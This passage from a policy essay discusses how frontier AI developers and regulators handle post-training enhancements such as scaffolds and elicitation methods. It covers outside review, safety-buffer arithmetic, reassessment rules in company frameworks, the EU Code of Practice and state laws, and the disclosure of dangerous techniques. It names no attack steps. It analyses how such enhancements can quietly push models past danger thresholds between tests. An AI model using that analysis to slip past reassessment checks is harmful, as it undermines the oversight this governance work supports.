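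Reviewers can also disagree with the developer. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone with only public information would have had much weaker grounds for disagreeing.

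That review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. A team that needed 12 weeks to respond to an enhancement would have been too late if it had waited for publication. To provide early warning, reviewers would have to report much sooner or in private.

They would also need more independence. Bot Mutiny lists several weak points in the arrangement at Anthropic. The company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

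An enhancement is harder to keep secret if it is small enough to explain in a sentence. A company can protect a huge set of training data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. But once a reviewer understands that a certain reward or order of steps makes the model much better, only a promise of confidentiality protects the secret. Companies could lower the risk by showing reviewers only old training runs, but a review of last year's methods has little value as a warning.

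Reviewers could partly solve this problem by reporting what a technique does but not how it works. For example, they might disclose that a method that used less than 1% of a model's training compute had raised the model's success on hacking tasks from 20% to 45%. A government could use that to judge whether other models' safety buffers were still wide enough. Testers couldn't use it to try the technique on an open-weight model, but they could start preparing on the assumption that someone soon would. Mowshowitz goes further, suggesting that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

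The case for outside review is strongest at the few companies that train the most advanced models, since an unannounced technique there could be months ahead of anything public. Outside review would have helped with o1, which OpenAI developed privately, but not with OpenClaw, which one person built in public over a weekend.

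## Rules for reassessing models and sharing warnings

A warning achieves little unless somebody has already agreed to act on it. Most of the rules for responding to warnings are in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, and a few are in law. Frameworks and laws can allow for unknown enhancements by including a safety buffer, which leaves a margin for them in advance, or a reassessment rule, which commits the developer to test the model again after a fixed time or when a particular event occurs.

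### How much a buffer can absorb

Suppose a developer judges that a model becomes dangerous once it is as capable as one trained with 600 units of compute. The developer chooses a sixfold buffer, so it applies protections starting at 100 units. Its new model is at 90 units, so it releases the model without protections. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 4 then raises the model to the equivalent of 360 units, still below the danger level. A later enhancement with a CEG of 10 raises it to 900 units, past the danger level, with no protections in place.

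A model tested at level C stays below the danger level D only while

G < D/C,

where G is the combined gain from every enhancement available. Several modest techniques can therefore exhaust a buffer as surely as one large one. Two techniques with gains of 3 would take the model in the example to 810 units if their gains multiplied in full.

Anthropic used a sixfold buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models is about a tenfold gain, so that enhancement alone could have exceeded the buffer.

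Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024. It acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that existing methods couldn't confidently predict how large a buffer should be. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It also disclosed that some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers. Such omissions shrink a buffer, because well-known techniques use up part of it before anyone invents a new one.

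### How often to test again

Regular reassessment limits how long an underestimate can last. If a developer tests every six months, a technique that appears just after one test goes untested for almost 26 weeks, and the average delay is 13 weeks. OpenClaw went from first release to wide adoption in about nine weeks.

The right size for a buffer depends on this interval, because the buffer has to cover everything that enhancements add until new protections are in place. If the total gain grows by a factor of g each year, and the interval plus the response takes t years, the smallest sufficient buffer is

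B = g^t.

The table uses three of the growth rates that Lifland and colleagues reported. It allows ten weeks after each interval for testing the model and adding safeguards.

| Growth in total gain per year | Buffer needed with tests every three months | Buffer needed with tests every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 40 times | 5.1 | 13 |

These figures are minimums because real gains come in jumps, and one large jump can exceed a buffer that would be wide enough on average.

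Testing more often can also make the tests less thorough. Anthropic originally tested every three months, but found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so it moved to six months. A developer could instead run a light test often and a thorough one only when there is a reason, such as a jump in leaderboard scores without a new model or an attack that used an unfamiliar scaffold. Few companies have promised to test in response to such outside events.

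### Anthropic's old and new policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that any model needing full testing was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. A footnote defined "widely accessible" as available to a moderately resourced group, without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure.

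The word "surprising" weakened the test, because Anthropic had to allow for the advances it expected, using what it called informal forecasts, but not for those it didn't. It also conceded that the future effects were very difficult to estimate. A test like this needs some form of early detection alongside it, because advances the developer didn't expect are the ones that make the original result wrong.

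Version 2.2 called for full testing after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure similar to the CEG, or the accumulation of six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no better measure of how much such methods had improved. The six-month trigger could apply to existing models as well as new ones, no matter who had invented the methods.

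Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It mentions post-training enhancements only in its record of past changes. Instead of the old test, Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and some internal ones. It also promises a separate analysis between reports in two cases:

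- when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed
- within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

An outsider's scaffold that makes an existing Claude model more dangerous fits neither case. The next Risk Report should take account of it, but each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee complete information about anything later. A technique that appears the day after one coverage date might therefore go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic is free to act sooner, but the policy doesn't require it to.

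Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February rewrite also removed all references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but had never had a formal threshold. This matters here because much of the best evidence for large gains from scaffolds concerns hacking. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so the omission doesn't mean that it ignores cyberattacks.

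Williams and Freund were more concerned that the new policy no longer implies that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Their overall view was still fairly positive, because they preferred honesty about what a single company can do to a promise it was unlikely to keep, and they valued the Risk Reports. The result is mixed for unknown enhancements, because the public gets a regular account of the risk from every released model, but Anthropic no longer has to show that a model would stay safe if somebody improved it.

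### What other companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Most of the frameworks' triggers for reassessing a model concern the company's own actions.

| Company | What starts a new assessment | Would an outsider's technique start one? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Six months at most since the last check | Yes, at the next check |
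| Naver | Three months, or a sixfold rise in performance | Yes, at the next quarterly test |
| OpenAI | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold | Not by itself |
| Google DeepMind | A later version of a model with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Not by itself |
| Amazon | A major update to a deployed model | No |

Microsoft's rule addresses the problem most directly. The company promises to check its models at least twice a year for "progress in post-training capability enhancements", such as better fine-tuning and tools. This first assessment is light, and only models that show frontier capabilities get a deeper one. The rule's value therefore depends on whether Microsoft's testers include the newest techniques in the light assessment.

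Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test its systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. It suggests using the amount of compute as an indicator of performance, because larger systems usually perform better. But an indicator based on training compute or model size wouldn't change if a better prompt or scaffold improved performance.

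OpenAI's framework states the underlying difficulty most clearly. The company regards any single round of tests "as a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, since scaffolds and elicitation keep improving. A developer therefore needs some rule for revisiting its test results. However, OpenAI's framework applies to deployments, such as a new frontier model, a much more capable agent or a decision to let customers fine-tune an existing model, and it sets no date for revisiting earlier results.

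Google DeepMind repeats its risk assessment for later versions of a model until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. Read literally, this rule lets it stop reassessing an older model that customers still use. The older model may still need reassessment even though the newer one has been assessed, because it may have weaker safeguards, and a good scaffold could raise its capabilities to a level for which Google DeepMind would now require stronger safeguards.

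### SaferAI's assessment of 12 frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by SaferAI, scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was how well a company describes how it accounts for post-training enhancements in its capability assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind got 25%, and the other seven got 10% or less.

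The frameworks are also uneven on related criteria. Naver scored 90% for how often it tests but 0% for explaining how it accounts for enhancements. OpenAI scored 90% for the thoroughness of its elicitation but 0% for testing frequency. A company needs both frequent and thorough testing, because a quarterly test with last year's scaffold would miss a new technique, and so would an excellent test that is never repeated.

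Ten of the 12 companies also scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in risk outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled or elicitation becoming cheaper. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it considers information that doesn't come from its own models.

On most criteria, a company could improve by copying a rival. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. Copying helps less with enhancements, since even the best descriptions earned only half marks. The overall scores barely reflect this problem, because the study's weights make the criterion worth less than 1% of the total.

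The study assessed published commitments, so a company that retests its models every week without promising to would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement. Anthropic's result is based on its policy before the February 2026 rewrite. It would probably be lower now, because SaferAI gave credit for a passage on widely accessible enhancements, and Anthropic has since removed that passage.

Two other companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. Google DeepMind had promised to update a model's safety case, the argument that its risks are acceptable, through adversarial testing and revised threat models. It now says only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with an option to give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Neither company clearly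 explained its changes, so outsiders can't easily tell a weaker commitment from a better-informed one.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's rules come closer to covering techniques invented by outsiders. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Several of the Code's measures, most of which METR quotes, are relevant to post-training enhancements.

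Signatories must test models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", for example by adjusting scaffolds, tools and inference compute, or by fine-tuning. This standard rises as public techniques improve, without anyone amending the Code. Throughout a model's life, signatories must also run lighter tests to help them decide whether a fuller assessment is necessary. They run these tests at suitable trigger points, which they can define by time, inference compute or the tools a model can use.

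The Code also requires companies to look beyond their own tests. Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather "model-independent information" through methods such as web searches, literature reviews and forecasts. Under Measure 3.5, they monitor a model after its release, and suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. Together, these measures come close to the public monitoring that Goemans and colleagues recommend, although companies can choose which methods to use.

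The most important rule is that signatories must update their Model Report, the document in which they justify their decision that a model's risks are acceptable, if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" the justification. This applies no matter who caused the change. For example, a signatory must revise its report if it knows that an outsider has published a scaffold that takes its model past a dangerous threshold. Signatories must also send the European AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models.

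The rule has two gaps. First, a company can't have reasonable grounds to believe something it hasn't noticed, so the duty depends on the company's monitoring. Second, the six-monthly update applies only to a company's most capable models, although older ones may be just as easy to enhance.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an older one. A scaffold built by someone else doesn't trigger this duty, because the developer hasn't changed or deployed anything. Developers also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries might cover an outside technique if the developer's staff had adopted it.

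The law could still cover these techniques indirectly. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company that committed in its framework to review enhancements every six months would be legally required to do so. But California doesn't require companies to make that commitment, and Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state would also have little to enforce if a framework said only that the company "may" do something.

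New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These duties again fall on developers, so an independent programmer who invents a dangerous scaffold would not have to report it. The model's developer would have nothing to report until an incident occurred.

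AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that these two laws and a third, from Illinois, all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company had carried out the reassessments it promised.

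States could close much of the gap by adding a short rule, modelled on the European one, that requires developers to reassess a model whenever they learn of something that undermines its last assessment. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad, so a change there could have wide influence.

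### Acting on a warning

When a test confirms that a technique makes a hosted model dangerous, the developer has several options. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed blocking certain responses, switching to a less capable model in one field, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If such measures weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the ones that changed least for customers.

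The best choice depends on how the technique works. If it needs thousands of attempts, limiting each customer's attempts makes it slower and more expensive, although an attacker could spread the work over many accounts. If it depends on one tool, the developer can restrict that tool. Both steps also affect honest customers, so it helps to know which part of a technique produces the gain.

Developers already make targeted changes of this kind. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announces tighter safeguards to stop people from using its models to find new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The restriction leaves the models' other abilities available.

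A pause in new releases is a much broader measure, but it does less to address dangerous post-training enhancements. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. A pause gives testers time and keeps stronger base models from the public, but people can still enhance the models they already have.

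Open-weight models need a different response, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer can delay its next release, and companies that host the model can restrict their own services, but neither step affects an attacker with a private copy. The remaining option is to protect the likely targets. For a hacking technique, that means fixing software faster, limiting what each account can reach and watching networks more closely. Suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen orders more strictly if the technique is biological.

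Defenders can also use the technique. A scaffold that finds flaws for attackers will find them for the software's owners, who have the source code and can start before the method becomes public. But the owners have to fix every serious flaw and persuade users to install the updates, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

A warning about open-weight models could also weaken the protections on other models. Several frameworks let a company judge its model's risk relative to what is already available. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Google DeepMind's framework allows a similar comparison with competitors. If a scaffold makes an open-weight model dangerous, a company could argue that its hosted model now adds little risk.

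This argument has some merit, since a restriction achieves less when an equally capable alternative is available to everyone. But it is easy to overuse, because the same scaffold would probably make a stronger hosted model more dangerous than the free one, and many people who would misuse a convenient service lack the skill to run a large model themselves. Under Anthropic's current policy, if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

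### Warning others without advertising the technique

A developer that finds a dangerous technique may be able to protect its own model in days, but the technique will often work on other companies' models too. Few companies have promised to tell anyone. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 frameworks at 25% or less on sharing information with other companies and governments. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Amazon come closest to covering this case, because both promise to share information about threats with other companies.

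Anthropic scored well for promising to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its existing standard provided. Version 3.4 doesn't repeat that promise, though Anthropic does promise to share recommendations with policymakers on detecting novel chemical and biological threats early.

The harder problem is that a public warning also reveals the technique to attackers. Suppose a developer discovers a technique that attackers would start using on their own in nine weeks. Defenders need ten weeks to prepare after learning of it, and attackers need two weeks to copy it from a public description.

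| What the developer does | Attackers start | Defenders are ready | Weeks of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | Week 9 | Week 19 | 10 |
| Warns the public | Week 2 | Week 10 | 8 |
| Warns defenders privately | Week 9 | Week 10 | 1 |
| Warns defenders privately, but the details leak in week 3 | Week 5 | Week 10 | 5 |

In this example, even a public warning is slightly better than silence, because without a warning the defenders start preparing only when the attacks begin. A private warning is much better than a public one, even if it leaks. Silence would be safest if attackers were unlikely ever to find the technique. A private warning would be impossible if the defenders were millions of ordinary computer users.

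Leaving the method out of a public warning makes the warning less dangerous, but some risk remains. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, yet DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after the announcement. DeepSeek may already have been working on its model, so the announcement may not have been what led to it. Still, it would be risky to assume that nobody else will work out how a known result was achieved for a year.

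Advice on defence often reveals less than a description of the danger. The British warning of November 2026, for example, advised organisations to follow standard security practice. An agency could have given the same advice months earlier without naming any framework, though organisations might have paid less attention to it.

Under coordinated disclosure in software security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar process for AI. People who find evidence of a dangerous capability would report it to a central coordinator, which would pass the important reports to those able to respond, such as government agencies and other developers. Reporting could be compulsory, voluntary or a mixture of the two.

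Enhancements fit this process less well than software flaws do. A flaw usually has one supplier who can fix it, while a scaffold may work on dozens of models, some of which nobody controls. A publication deadline puts pressure on a software supplier, but an open-weight model has no supplier to pressure. A coordinator would instead have to time publication based on defenders' progress and how likely someone else was to find the same technique. The inventor may also not know that the technique is dangerous, and may have published it before anyone could ask for a delay.

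The sensible response therefore depends on whether the technique is already public and whether it works on open-weight models.

| | Works only on hosted models | Also works on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Few people know the technique | Tell the affected developers privately, and publish once they have added safeguards | Tell testers and defenders privately, and delay the details for as long as secrecy is likely to last |
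| The technique is already public | Tell every affected developer at once | Publish advice on defence immediately |

Secrecy has little value for cases in the bottom row. The ARTEX attack framework was already circulating widely when the FBI described it, so the description probably helped defenders more than attackers.

Companies have a commercial reason to stay silent, because a technique that makes a model better at hacking may also make it better at programming, and its inventor won't want to give rivals that advantage. A coordinator could reduce this problem by telling other developers how large the gain is and which models it affects, and giving the full method only to testers bound by confidentiality. Governments may have a reason to stay silent too, because an intelligence agency that learns of a better way to break into networks may prefer to use it rather than warn defenders. Placing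 the coordinator inside a civilian agency, with a duty to inform defenders, would lower that risk.

A case from December 2026 suggests how this might work. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. A weakness in cryptography differs from a method of improving a model, but the companies faced the same choice about whom to tell first.

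Responding in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The same is true of enhancements, which usually cost far less to rediscover than a frontier model costs to train. A private warning can give defenders a head start, but they should plan for a short one.
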